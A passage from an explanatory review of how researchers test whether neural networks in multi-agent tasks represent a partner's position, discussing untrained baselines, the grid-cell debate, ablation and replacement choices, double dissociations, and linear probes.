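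Some units in the two-agent networks also responded to the agents' relative position. Most maps of unit activity by relative position contained almost no spatial information, but a few contained a lot, and many of the strongest peaked where the agents were close together. Border units were most active when both agents were near walls, and band units were most active when the distance between the agents had certain regularly spaced values.

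Redman and colleagues tested which units mattered most by removing the highest-scoring units of each type, in five amounts from 5 to 25 per cent of the network. They compared the resulting errors with those after ten random ablations of the same size in each network.

| Units removed | One-agent networks: worse than random? | Two-agent networks: worse than random? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | From 10% upwards | Never |
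| Border | At every amount | At 20% only |
| Band | At every amount | At 5% and 10% only |
| Relative position | Not applicable | At every amount |

In the border and band results for the one-agent networks, every targeted ablation did more damage than every random one at each amount of ablation. The p-value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at every amount, the lowest possible when comparing five targeted ablations with 50 random ones.

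In the two-agent networks, only three of the 15 tests on grid, border and band units gave a p-value below 0.05. The lowest was 0.014, which is not convincing among 15 tests. The five tests on relative position gave p-values between about 0.0005 and 0.007, and all remain significant after correction for the number of tests. The p-values are probably somewhat too low, because the random ablations included ten from each network and so were not independent.

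These networks were never trained to output relative position, whereas the maze module was explicitly trained to output distance. The networks' tuning to relative position is therefore better evidence than the module's distance tuning that units can become tuned to a variable without being trained to output it.

But a simpler mechanism could produce a similar pattern. In the corridor, a unit could receive an input of 1 for each agent at the left end and output only the amount by which the total exceeds 1. Its activity would be 1 when both agents are on the left and 0 otherwise. Its relative map would average 0.5 when the agents are at the same end and 0 when they are apart, so the unit would seem to be tuned to closeness, although it only adds two place signals and applies a threshold. The network's real units also output zero until their input is high enough, so some of their relative tuning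 could arise in this way.

A unit like this also carries information about place, so removing it could increase the error even if the network does not use relative position. Redman and colleagues expected relative-position units to matter because two agents are harder to track when they are close together. They could test this more directly by checking whether ablation increases the error most when the agents are close.

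### Partners that are neither an input nor a target

A better test of whether tuning to a partner's position arises when the task doesn't require it would use an agent that perceives its partner only through its senses and is rewarded for something else. *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation* (2026) comes close. It trained agents to reach a patch by sight among untrained agents, some of which took direct routes while others moved at random. Some of the trained agents mostly found their own way, and others learned to follow. In the followers, some units were active only when another agent was in view, and their activity varied with its distance.

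The network received images rather than coordinates, so it had to extract any information about the other agent's position from them. A nearby agent looks larger than a distant one, so a unit that responds to the size of a figure in view would have the same distance tuning without representing where the other agent is in the room.

Electric sensing raises a similar problem. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* (2025) describes simulated fish that learned from rewards to search for food with an electric sense. The distance to the nearest fish was among the easiest of the tested quantities to decode from the network's activity. Since an electric signal weakens with distance, some of this information was already in the input.

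Hiding the partner is one way to separate its position from the sensory signal. If a unit still tracks the partner's position after the partner goes behind a wall, the unit cannot be responding to the partner's current appearance. The network must be estimating the position from earlier input, perhaps combined with learned patterns in how the partner moves. The test should include partners that enter at the same place and speed but take different routes behind the wall, because a unit that only continued the last observed motion would then make predictable errors.

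Some researchers train networks directly to track a partner's location. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), the agent has an extra output for the partner's location, and training gives more weight to examples in which the partner is out of sight. This may well make the agent a better teammate, but it also explicitly trains the network to represent the hidden partner's location, so finding such a signal would not show that it arose from the task alone.

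Extra outputs can affect what a network retains about things other than position. *SkyNet* (2026) describes networks that play a card game, some of them trained with extra outputs. The researchers tried to predict the total of the opponent's hidden cards from each network's activity. They could not do so in the ordinary network. In the network with extra outputs, activity in one layer explained about 17 per cent of the variance in that total, although activity in an earlier layer gave no useful prediction.

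A convincing experiment on position tuning would use a network with no outputs about the partner and reward the agent only for its own task. It would also vary how much the partner matters to that task. For instance, one group of agents could train with partners that know where the food is, and another with partners that wander at random. If only the first group develops units that track a hidden partner's position, the tuning probably arises because it helps the agents find food. If both groups develop them, the tuning may be a by-product of learning to predict moving things in general.

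*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) applies a similar approach to partners' hidden traits. The researchers train agents only on the task, with partners whose traits vary between episodes, and look for a model of the partner in the agents' memory.

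## Networks with no social task as a baseline

Suppose 30 per cent of the units in a trained network pass a test for partner tuning. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how many would pass in a network that never had to track anyone. Any network that receives input about a partner contains units related to the partner even before training. Shuffling the records doesn't account for these units, because it shows only how a unit unrelated to the partner would score.

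For example, take an untrained unit that adds the two agents' positions with random weights,

r = w₁s + w₂p,

where s and p are +1 or −1 for the two ends of the corridor, the agents move independently, and both weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero. The partner's position then accounts for w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²) of the unit's variance. Call the unit a social place cell if this share is above 80 per cent, a place cell if it is below 20 per cent, and mixed otherwise. About 30 per cent of such units are social place cells, 30 per cent are place cells and 40 per cent are mixed. The social ones would even pass a test that holds the self still and moves the partner, since their activity does depend on p. But the network has learned nothing about the partner.

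### Place cells in image-recognition networks

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for ordinary spatial cells in networks with no spatial task. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, three networks designed to name the object in a photograph, and tested each one both with random weights and after training on photographs. The networks had no memory and received no information about movement.

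The researchers built a virtual laboratory with a square area for an agent to move in. At each of 289 points on a 17 by 17 grid, the agent took 24 pictures, turning 15 degrees between them, which makes 6,936 pictures in all. The researchers fed these to the networks and classified the units using criteria from neuroscience:

- A place unit had a field that covered at least 10 pixels of its activity map and at most half of the area.
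- A head-direction unit was more active when the agent faced a particular way. To measure this, the researchers drew an arrow for each of the 24 directions, as long as the unit's average activity in that direction, and took the length of the average arrow.
- A border unit was more active within three grid steps of a wall than in the centre, with a score above 0.5.

Many units in the trained VGG-16 met these criteria. Most units in every layer had mixed selectivity, often for both place and direction. Networks with random weights also contained place, border and head-direction units.

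The view from one spot looks much like the view from a spot nearby, so a random weighted sum of the pixels changes gradually as the agent moves. If a unit outputs zero whenever this sum is below a threshold, it will be active in one or more patches of the environment. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (2025) models real place fields similarly, as the regions where a smooth random function exceeds a threshold. The model's predictions about the shapes of fields held in both bats and rodents.

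Luo and colleagues also fitted linear decoders to read the agent's location, heading and distance to the nearest wall from the units' activity. They fitted the decoders on some locations and tested them on others. With 30 per cent of locations used for fitting, every network, including the untrained ones, did better than random guessing or always naming the centre of the area. The untrained VGG-16 did worse than the trained one.

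The researchers then excluded the units with the highest place, border or direction scores and refitted the decoders. Excluding even a large share of the units this way hardly changed the errors, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest weights in the decoder increased the errors more, but some decoding was still possible. Information about location was therefore spread widely across the networks. However, a refitted decoder can use whatever units remain, so the result does not show how a network that relied on the excluded units would perform without them.

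### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the paper with an assessment that called the findings important but the direct evidence for the conclusion incomplete. The reviews of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raise several objections:

- The tuning differed from that in brains. Nearly all the tuned units also depended on direction, whereas many hippocampal neurons do not, and the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle.
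- The walls of the virtual room had distinctive features that might make location unusually easy to read.
- Spatial cells in rodents persist in the dark, when an image-recognition network would have nothing to work with.
- Decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is easy and is not a test of spatial cognition. The networks never had to navigate, so the experiment could not show that spatial cells are superfluous for navigation.
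- Fitting a decoder to positions arguably turns an image network into a spatial one.

Luo and colleagues responded that they had proposed a null hypothesis and not a model of the brain. They defended linear decoders as standard practice and pointed out that the untrained networks had also supported decoding. They planned further tests with blurred images and different rooms.

They seem to be right about the decoders, because fitting one did not change the network's weights and the classification of units did not depend on it. The other objections undermine the claim that spatial cells in brains are superfluous, but not the more modest conclusion that units can meet common criteria for spatial cells in a network that nobody trained to navigate. One reviewer added that a null hypothesis is only a starting point, and that researchers must test whether the brain's tuning is quantitatively better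 than the control's. The same applies to a trained network with partner-tuned units.

### Grid patterns and training targets

An untrained baseline cannot show which part of training produces the tuning that training adds. Researchers have argued for years about which part produces grid units, which respond at locations that form a triangular lattice. Several papers had reported that these units emerge when networks learn path integration. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, training settings and target outputs. Most learned to locate the agent to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit passed the threshold for being grid-like.

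Whether grid units appeared depended mostly on the target outputs. When the targets were coordinates or simple bumps of activity, grid units did not appear in the standard architecture. They appeared when each target was a bump with a dip around it, and only for a narrow range of shapes. The width of the bump also set the spacing of the grid. When the targets were more like real place cells, with fields of different sizes and several fields per output, the networks located the agent just as well but had no grid units.

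A one-dimensional example shows why the dip matters. Suppose that the similarity between the target outputs for two places depends on the distance d between them as

C(d) = a exp(−d²/2σ²) − b exp(−d²/2τ²),

where the second term, which is wider, comes from the dip. The strength of a pattern with spatial frequency k in these targets is proportional to

aσ exp(−σ²k²/2) − bτ exp(−τ²k²/2).

With a = 1, σ = 1, b = 0.5 and τ = 2, the strength is zero at k = 0 and highest at k ≈ 0.96, so the strongest pattern repeats about every 6.5 units of distance. Without the dip (b = 0), the strength is highest at k = 0, so the strongest pattern does not repeat. Training tends to favour the strongest patterns in the targets, and in two dimensions these can combine into a lattice.

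Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory already predicted these results. They argued that hexagonal grids emerge robustly under the conditions the theory specifies, and not otherwise. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* gives the full theory. The conditions include activity that cannot be negative and targets with a central bump and a surrounding dip.

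Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, took this reply as support for their main point. They argued that a theory about the shape of the targets is not a theory of path integration, and that the same targets had produced grid units in networks with no velocity input. They also disputed the theory's reliability, because most networks did not develop grids even within the range where it predicts them. For one network that developed grids, two others that differed from it only in random seed did not.

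They also examined a more complex network, in which simple bumps had produced square lattices. This network combined an LSTM with a further layer trained with 50 per cent dropout. When they reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network located the agent just as well. Fang and colleagues also report grid-like patterns in their maze module, which was trained on two agents and likewise combines an LSTM with a further layer trained with dropout. Those patterns may therefore result more from dropout than from path integration or the presence of a partner.

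### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, agree with parts of both positions. They think the theory could survive the finding that grids appear only for certain settings, since the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned that recordings of real place cells do not show the dip the theory depends on.

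But Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration still matters. Models that only have to encode position can produce lattices, but the orientations of those lattices differ by about 30 degrees. Adding path integration aligns them, as in the brain. To produce several sets of grid units with different spacings, a model also needs a training objective that rewards separating positions it still confuses, but not further separating positions it already distinguishes well. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an efficient code for path integration under biological limits, although no single model yet reproduces all the main properties of grid cells. Reviewers thought the paper overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims.

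Path integration alone therefore does not reliably produce grid units. Researchers still disagree about whether the additional ingredients are discoveries about the brain or choices made to get grids.

Recordings from young animals complicate the comparison with untrained networks. *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (2026) reports that the characteristic structure of grid-cell population activity appears in rat pups by the tenth day after birth, before their eyes and ears open and they start to explore. Unlike a network with random weights, a brain with no experience of navigation has therefore already been organised by evolution and early development.

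Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete expect networks that solve the same task to share the abstract information the task requires, but not the tuning of single units. A network that has to track a partner may therefore encode the partner's position without having social place cells.

### Three baselines for partner tuning

Three comparison networks can help to identify where partner tuning comes from.

| Comparison network | If partner tuning is just as common there |
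|---|---|
| Same architecture, untrained | The architecture and inputs are enough to produce it |
| Same architecture, trained only on self position but shown the partner | The network did not need training to track the partner |
| Same two-agent task, different target code | The tuning does not depend on the original target code |

A high count in either of the first two networks weakens the claim that learning to track the partner produced the tuning, while a high count in the third strengthens it. None of the three counts shows whether the network processes the partner differently from a moving object.

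The untrained network should receive inputs recorded from the trained one. If it controlled its own agent, the agent would wander, which would change how the two agents' positions are related. The researcher can then set the cut-off for partner tuning so that only 5 per cent of untrained units pass. In the example with random weights, this would raise the cut-off from 80 to 99.4 per cent of the variance. In a path-integration network, it also makes sense to measure tuning late in a long path. The inputs include the starting positions, so an untrained network can reflect them early on, but errors will probably build up until it no longer tracks the partner.

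The second baseline controls for the general effects of learning a spatial task. In Fang and colleagues' module, the researcher would keep both agents' movements as inputs but train the network only on the self's place and heading. If the same LSTM processes both streams, learning to add up the self's movements may also lead it to add up the partner's. Training might instead suppress the partner's stream because that stream interferes with locating the self. The agents need to move independently during this training, because in the corridor where they usually stay at opposite ends, the partner's position is a useful clue to the self's. Tracking the partner would therefore help even a network trained only to locate the self.

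For the third baseline, the network could output the partner's coordinates, or the partner's position relative to the self, instead of a set of place-like bumps. Relative position provides the same information once the network also knows where the self is. If partner fields stay fixed in the room when the targets are fixed in the room, but move with the self when the targets are relative, the choice of targets explains which coordinates the fields use. Rotating the target code, so that each output becomes a mixture of the old ones, would be a poor test. If training minimises squared error, the rotation leaves the similarities between places unchanged, and the output weights can compensate for it without any change to earlier layers.

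The two-agent studies made some related comparisons. Fang and colleagues used an untrained network as a reference for predicting the partner's path. They also graphed specialised units over the course of training, which is relevant to the first baseline. Counting these units before training, with the same inputs and cut-offs, would show how many of them training added. Redman and colleagues came closest to the second baseline by comparing one-agent and two-agent networks, and they found that tracking a second agent changes the grid, border and band patterns. But relative position had no meaning for the one-agent networks, so the comparison cannot show how much tuning to relative position would arise in a network that receives a second agent's movements without having to track it.

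The third baseline matters for both studies because their main results come from networks with place-like targets. Redman and colleagues trained their networks on targets that even had the surrounding dip at the centre of the grid dispute. Training the same networks to output coordinates instead would show whether the changes in grid, border and band patterns come from tracking a second agent or from the shape of the targets.

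## Ablation tests

The baselines show whether training produced a network's partner tuning, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, a researcher can ablate the partner-tuned units and see what the network can no longer do. The result depends heavily on what replaces the units' activity, and on what else the researcher removes and measures for comparison.

### The procedure

Suppose a network controls an agent that has to find its own way and also keep track of a partner. A careful test has seven steps, all with the network's weights frozen:

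1. Divide the test episodes into two sets. Use only the first set to choose the partner-tuned units, with controls for self position and the other task variables.
2. Pick a partner measure, such as the error in predicting the partner's position, and a self measure, such as the error in reporting the agent's own position.
3. Run the intact network on the second set and record both measures.
4. Run it again from the same starting positions with the chosen units ablated.
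5. Repeat step 4 with many matched random ablations.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with units tuned to self position.
7. Repeat the whole test in several networks trained from different starting weights.

The two sets of episodes need to be separate because the highest partner scores in any set are partly due to luck. If the researcher measured the damage in the episodes used to score the units, the same luck could make the high-scoring units look important.

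A good comparison for ablating the tuned units is ablating the same number of other units from the same layer, with similar variance and outgoing weights. A unit with activity r adds w × r to the input of a unit in the next layer, where w is the weight of the connection. If the ablation replaces r with its mean, that input changes by an average squared amount of w² Var(r). Twenty units that hardly vary are therefore a poor comparison for twenty that vary a lot.

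The number of random ablations matters too. If removing partner-tuned units does more damage than any of m random ablations, the probability that this happened by chance is 1/(m + 1), which is 5 per cent for 19 random ablations and 0.1 per cent for 999.

A handful of random ablations can be badly misleading. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, trained an agent to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. They set blocks of 20 neighbouring units to zero in a layer of 400. Almost all the blocks made little difference, but the agent failed when either units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 were removed. Neighbouring units in such a layer have no special relation to one another, so these were in effect random ablations. A researcher who tried only five blocks would probably have missed both of the important ones and concluded that random damage is harmless.

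### Zero, the mean or a value from another episode

Ablating a unit means replacing its activity with another value, because the next layer still takes an input from it. Researchers usually use zero, the unit's mean activity, or its activity at a step from another episode. The table compares how much each choice disturbs the next layer for two example units, each connected to that layer with a weight of 1. One unit is steady (mean 5, variance 1), and the other is rarely active (10 at one step in ten, otherwise 0).

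| Replacement | Average squared change | Steady unit | Rarely active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Var(r) + r̄² | 26 | 10 |
| Mean | Var(r) | 1 | 9 |
| Value from another episode | 2 Var(r) | 2 | 18 |

Zero is a natural replacement value for a unit that is usually silent. But setting the steady unit to zero gives the next layer a value it doesn't normally receive, and lowers its input by about 5 at every step. This could silence the next layer whether or not the unit carried any information about the partner.

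Setting a unit to its mean avoids this constant shift, but the mean may also be a value that never occurs. The rarely active unit has a mean of 1 but is only ever at 0 or 10. If a group of units represents the partner's position, setting them all to their means produces a blend of every position, which may not resemble any real one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*) found that setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero in the image-recognition networks they studied. This may be because many of the units were usually silent. Setting such a unit to zero would change nothing for most images, while setting it to its mean would change its activity at least a little for every image.

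Replacing each ablated unit's activity with its value from another episode keeps that activity realistic. If all the values come from the same moment, the units' joint pattern is also realistic, but it may contradict the rest of the network. The ablated units might indicate that the partner is on the right while other units still indicate the left, a conflict that may never have occurred in training. Because the ablation then adds false information about the partner as well as removing true information, the damage may exaggerate how much the network normally relies on these units.

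In a network with memory, all three kinds of disturbance feed back into later steps and can grow. One check is to measure how far the remaining units move outside their normal range. If matched random ablations push them just as far without harming the partner measure, abnormal activity alone does not explain the result. It also helps to try all three replacements, since they distort the network in different ways.

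### Single and double dissociation

When an ablation impairs one ability more than another, the result is a single dissociation. If a different ablation shows the opposite pattern, the two results together form a double dissociation. The invented numbers below show how often a network correctly reports which side each agent is on.

| Units removed (invented data) | Self side correct | Partner side correct |
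|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 90% |
| Matched random | 99.7% | 88% |
| Partner-tuned | 93% | 74% |
| Self-tuned | 75% | 88% |

Removing the partner-tuned units lowers performance by 16 percentage points on the partner task and by only 7 on the self task. It also does more damage than the random ablation. The units may specialise in the partner, but general damage could produce the same numbers if the partner task is harder.

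Suppose the network reads each agent's side from a noisy signal, whose average distance from the decision threshold is 3 times the typical size of the noise for the self but only 1.28 times for the partner. If the noise is normally distributed, this gives the intact network's scores of 99.9 and 90 per cent. If the ablation doubles the noise in both signals, the distances become 1.5 and 0.64 times the noise, and the scores fall to 93 and 74 per cent. The partner score falls further even though the noise doubles in both signals, so the removed units may just be more important than average for everything the network does.

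The last row of the table rules this out, because removing the self-tuned units harms the self task much more than the partner task. General damage could not have that effect if the partner task is more fragile. Researchers can also make the self task harder, for example by requiring a more exact position, until the intact network is equally accurate on both tasks.

Meyes and colleagues report a pattern that resembles a double dissociation between layers. They trained agents on three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum with no cart. Ablations in the first layer mostly harmed performance on the two swing-up tasks, while the balancing agent could usually still balance the pole with half the layer removed. In the second layer, small ablations severely harmed performance on the two cart tasks, but removing up to a third of the units had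 only a marginal effect on the pendulum task. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. However, each agent learned only one task, so the layers may differ in how much spare capacity each task left in them rather than in what they represent.

A double dissociation within one network would be stronger evidence, but it would still not show what the units represent. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a chip from early home computers and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games. Some transistors were essential to only one game. But transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Similarly, a unit whose loss affects only the partner task might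 perform a general calculation that the self task does not need.

The absence of a dissociation isn't conclusive either. In the earlier example of two mixed units, with activities s + p and s − p, removing either one would harm both the self task and the partner task, even though the network uses the partner's position.

### Ablation inherits the task confound

In the corridor where the agents are in opposite halves 90 per cent of the time, a network can predict the partner's side using only a unit that is on when the self is on the left. The network predicts that the partner is on the right when this unit is on and on the left when it is off, and is correct 90 per cent of the time.

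If a researcher sets the unit to zero, the network always predicts left. The partner is on the left half the time, so accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent. The network now predicts the partner's position no better than chance, although it never had a partner-tuned unit.

Matched random ablations do not reveal the mistake, because removing other units leaves partner accuracy at 90 per cent. Measuring self accuracy reveals it if the network uses the same unit to report its own side. But suppose the network has two identical copies of the unit and uses the first to report its own side and the second to predict the partner's. Removing the first copy cuts self accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent and leaves partner accuracy at 90. Removing the second cuts partner accuracy from 90 to 50 per cent and leaves self accuracy at 100. The result is a perfect double dissociation, even though the network has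 no information about the partner beyond what its own position implies.

The simplest remedy is to test the network in episodes where the agents move independently. The intact network is then correct only 50 per cent of the time, so it has no above-chance accuracy for the ablation to remove. A network that tracks its partner should do well in these episodes until it loses the relevant units.

Alternatively, the researcher can exchange a unit's values only between moments when the self is in the same place. A unit that depends only on self position then receives the value it already had, and accuracy stays at 90 per cent. If the network instead predicts the partner's position perfectly from a unit that follows the partner, accuracy falls from 100 to 82 per cent, because the exchanged value is correct with probability 0.9² + 0.1². Like conditional mutual information, this test measures only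 what the unit adds to self position. The self's goal and the other task variables should also match, or the exchange will disrupt the unit's information about them too.

### Whether selective units matter

Many researchers assume that a sharply tuned unit must be important. Morcos and colleagues tested this with units selective for classes of images, using the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

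where μ_max is a unit's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. They removed units one at a time and compared the damage with the index. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a larger one that recognised objects in photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they measured tuning with mutual information.

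Average accuracy can hide more specific effects, though. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing some units harmed the recognition of particular classes. The damage was more concentrated on a few classes than when random weighted combinations of units were removed, although the difference in overall accuracy was small. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes related work in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, often leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The impaired class was not always the unit's preferred class.

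A more specific test for social place cells is to remove the units with fields in one corner and compare the network's errors across partner positions. If the network uses those units to locate its partner, removing them should cause errors mainly when the partner is in that corner. Averaging errors over the whole floor would dilute the effect and would not distinguish a local loss from general damage.

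*Selectivity considered harmful* also points out that ablation shows whether a trained network depends on its selective units, but not whether it needed to develop them. The researchers therefore changed the training to discourage or encourage selectivity, and found that networks with much less selectivity could still perform well. Similarly, a network that depends on social place cells might have learned the task just as well with mixed units.

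In spatial tasks, the results are mixed. Modellers of the entorhinal cortex removed grid and border units from two networks trained on path integration. Performance fell by at most 1 to 4 per cent, even when they removed about a fifth of a layer. Removing equal numbers of units with less recognisable tuning did about as much damage. When grid units were defined loosely, removing them did slightly more damage than removing the other units in one network and slightly less in the other. Redman and colleagues, however, found that ablating relative-position units did more damage than ablating random ones at every amount tested.

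### Redundancy and compensation

An ablation may do little damage because other units carry the same information. Suppose a network predicts the partner's side by adding up 100 equally informative units with independent noise, and is correct 90 per cent of the time. Setting 10 of them to their means lowers accuracy only to about 89 per cent, and setting 50 to their means lowers it to about 82 per cent. A researcher who ablated only 10 might conclude that the network doesn't use them, although it uses all 100.

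It is better to remove units cumulatively, starting with the most strongly tuned, and to compare the growing loss with the loss from removing units at random. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes one group's experiments, in which removing single units gave no sign that selective units were important, but removing many of them together suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

Dropout, which silences a share of units during training, makes redundancy more likely. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to other units, but it needs only enough copies to withstand the share silenced in training. In their networks trained with 10 to 30 per cent dropout, accuracy on the training data hardly fell until they ablated more units than dropout had silenced. The bottleneck layer in the maze module, where the first artificial social place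 cells appeared, had 50 per cent dropout, so removing a few of its units might do little harm even if the network relies on the information they carry.

Later layers can also compensate for a removed unit by using another source of information. For example, if a unit stores where the agent last saw its partner, removing it may have no effect while the partner is in view, because later layers can use the current image instead. Removing it would have an effect when the partner is behind a wall. Because the weights are frozen, the network can compensate only through existing connections, whereas a brain may reorganise itself after a lesion. Retraining the network after the ablation shows whether it can learn to perform the task without the units, but not whether it was using them before.

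Meyes and colleagues found that removing certain blocks of units raised an agent's reward, and suggested that some units play competing roles. If a partner signal helps in some situations and hinders in others, removing it could leave the average score unchanged.

### Units for waiting and going ahead

*Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent test in networks with two agents. The researchers trained ten pairs of networks on a game in which each agent moves in its own half of a grid. The agents earn a reward only if both enter their ports, a move called a poke, within two steps of each other. An agent that pokes alone incurs a small penalty, called a miss. Each network receives the coordinates of both agents.

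The researchers defined "hold" units as those most active when the agent was near its port and the partner was far from its own, and "proceed" units as those most active when both agents were near their ports. They zeroed up to 40 of each network's 256 units, starting with those most strongly correlated with the relevant distances.

Both ablations reduced the number of successful trials. Removing the hold units made the agents miss more, though they poked about as often as before, while removing the proceed units made them poke 73 per cent less without missing more. Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed enough of them to match the tuned units in variance.

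The random units had no significant relation to the task, so their smaller effect is not surprising. Comparing hold and proceed units is more informative because both groups are related to the task. The result comes close to a double dissociation, but the two outcomes are not independent, since an agent that rarely pokes has few chances to miss. If the number of misses stayed the same while pokes fell by 73 per cent, the share of pokes that missed would have risen almost fourfold.

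The task also partly confounds the choice of units. Jiang and colleagues identified hold units by their correlation with the difference between the two agents' distances. If these distances are independent and have equal variance, a unit that follows only the self's distance still has a correlation of 0.71 with the difference. Proceed units had to correlate with both distances, but successful agents approach their ports together, so a unit that follows only the self's distance could easily meet this criterion. Removing such units would probably reduce poking too. The hold result is harder to explain this way, because the agents still poked but chose worse moments.

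The networks as a whole use the partner's position. When the researchers removed it from the inputs, successful trials fell sharply in the cooperative game but not in a version where each agent earned rewards alone. It is still uncertain which units carry the information.

Jiang and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into ports at nearly the same time. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex, a region where activity reflected the partner's location, made the mice cooperate less well. But the inhibition affected neurons in the region generally, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the role of specific representations.

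### Activity shared between two agents

An ablation can also remove a pattern of activity spread across many units. Members of the same research group did this in Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, a study of mice and artificial agents. In pairs of freely interacting mice, they recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social behaviour. They looked for weighted sums of activity, one in each brain, that rose and fell together. If x and y are the activities of the two sets of neurons, the method chooses weights a and b, each of length 1, that maximise

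cov(a · x, b · y).

It then looks for further pairs of weights at right angles to the earlier ones. The researchers used the term "shared dimensions" for the pairs that were correlated above chance, and treated the remaining activity as unique to each mouse.

Shared dimensions appeared when the mice could interact but not when a divider separated them. They accounted for about 30 per cent of the variance in inhibitory neurons and about 5 per cent in excitatory neurons. Behaviour could explain some of the variance in the inhibitory neurons' shared dimensions, and 20 per cent of that explainable variance came from partner behaviour that was not coordinated with the mouse's own, so these dimensions did not just reflect coordinated movement.

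The researchers could not selectively remove these dimensions from the mice. When they recalculated the correlation between brains without the inhibitory neurons that responded to social behaviour, the correlation fell. But this changed only the calculation, so it doesn't test whether those neurons affect behaviour.

For the artificial version, the researchers trained ten pairs of agents on a 10 by 10 grid. In each pair, a chaser earned rewards for colliding with an explorer, which earned rewards for visiting new squares. These agents' networks developed many more shared dimensions than those of agents trained without the chase. Agents that could see each other but had no chase developed almost none, so a common view of the grid does not explain the difference.

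The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's activity before the network computed its next move. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed farther away on average. Removing 25 random dimensions with about the same total variance had no significant effect on these measures.

This is good evidence that the removed activity affects the chaser's behavior, but it does not show that the effect is specifically social. All three outcomes concern the partner, and a chaser that had lost control of its movements would do worse on all of them. In other comparisons, Zhang and colleagues had already counted how many new squares the chasers visited. Repeating that count after the ablation would have provided a measure of the chaser's own movement.

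The random comparison has a related weakness. The chaser's scores for its four possible moves depend on only four directions in the activity of its 256 units. Its movements are closely related to the explorer's, so the shared dimensions may contain much of the signal that controls movement. Twenty-five truly random directions would contain only about a tenth of that signal on average. A fairer comparison would match the two sets of removed dimensions on their influence on the agent's moves as well as on variance.

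UCLA Health's announcement of the study, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, describes the ablation as direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The experiment did not test synchrony separately from the information in the synchronised activity. Removing the shared dimensions breaks the match between the two networks, but it also removes any information they carry about the explorer's position. A chaser that could no longer see the explorer would probably lose both synchrony and collisions, even if synchrony itself had no effect on behaviour.

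## Reading and rewriting the partner's position

An ablation can show that a network depends on certain units, but not that it depends on them because they carry the partner's position. A more specific test replaces the activity that encodes one partner position with the activity that encodes another, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Researchers first have to find that activity, often using a probe, a simple model trained to predict a variable from a network's activity.

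### Training a probe

The researcher freezes the network, runs many episodes and records the partner's square at each time step, along with the activity of every unit in a layer. The most common type of probe is linear. It has a list of weights wₖ for each square k, with one weight per unit, and gives the square the score

lₖ = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activities, and the dot means multiplying each activity by its weight and adding the results. The probe's answer is the square with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to fit some of the episodes, and the researcher then measures accuracy on the rest.

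A probe reads the whole layer, so it can find a position that no single unit shows clearly, for example by combining the two mixed units s + p and s − p. The decoders in the animal studies are probes in this sense, as is the one that transferred between avatar and prey in human recordings.

### High accuracy for trivial reasons

Even an untrained layer passes on some of what the agent sees, so the first control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. A layer cannot contain information that never entered the network, so if the probe on the layer scores better, that means only that the network has made the partner's position easier to decode. If the network has memory, the raw-input probe also needs the earlier inputs. Otherwise the probe on the layer may score better just because it has access to more information.

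The partner's position may also be predictable from s. In the corridor where the agents usually keep to opposite halves, a probe given only s is right 90 per cent of the time, so a probe given the units' activity has to do better than that. The self's goal can also provide information about the partner. If two agents always head for different places out of three, knowing one agent's goal raises the chance of guessing the other's from 33 to 50 per cent.

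An agent's own behavior can make probe results misleading. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) compared probes on data from agents' own play with probes on data from random play. In ten of its tasks, the network had seemed to track a hidden state only because the agent visited some states much more than others.

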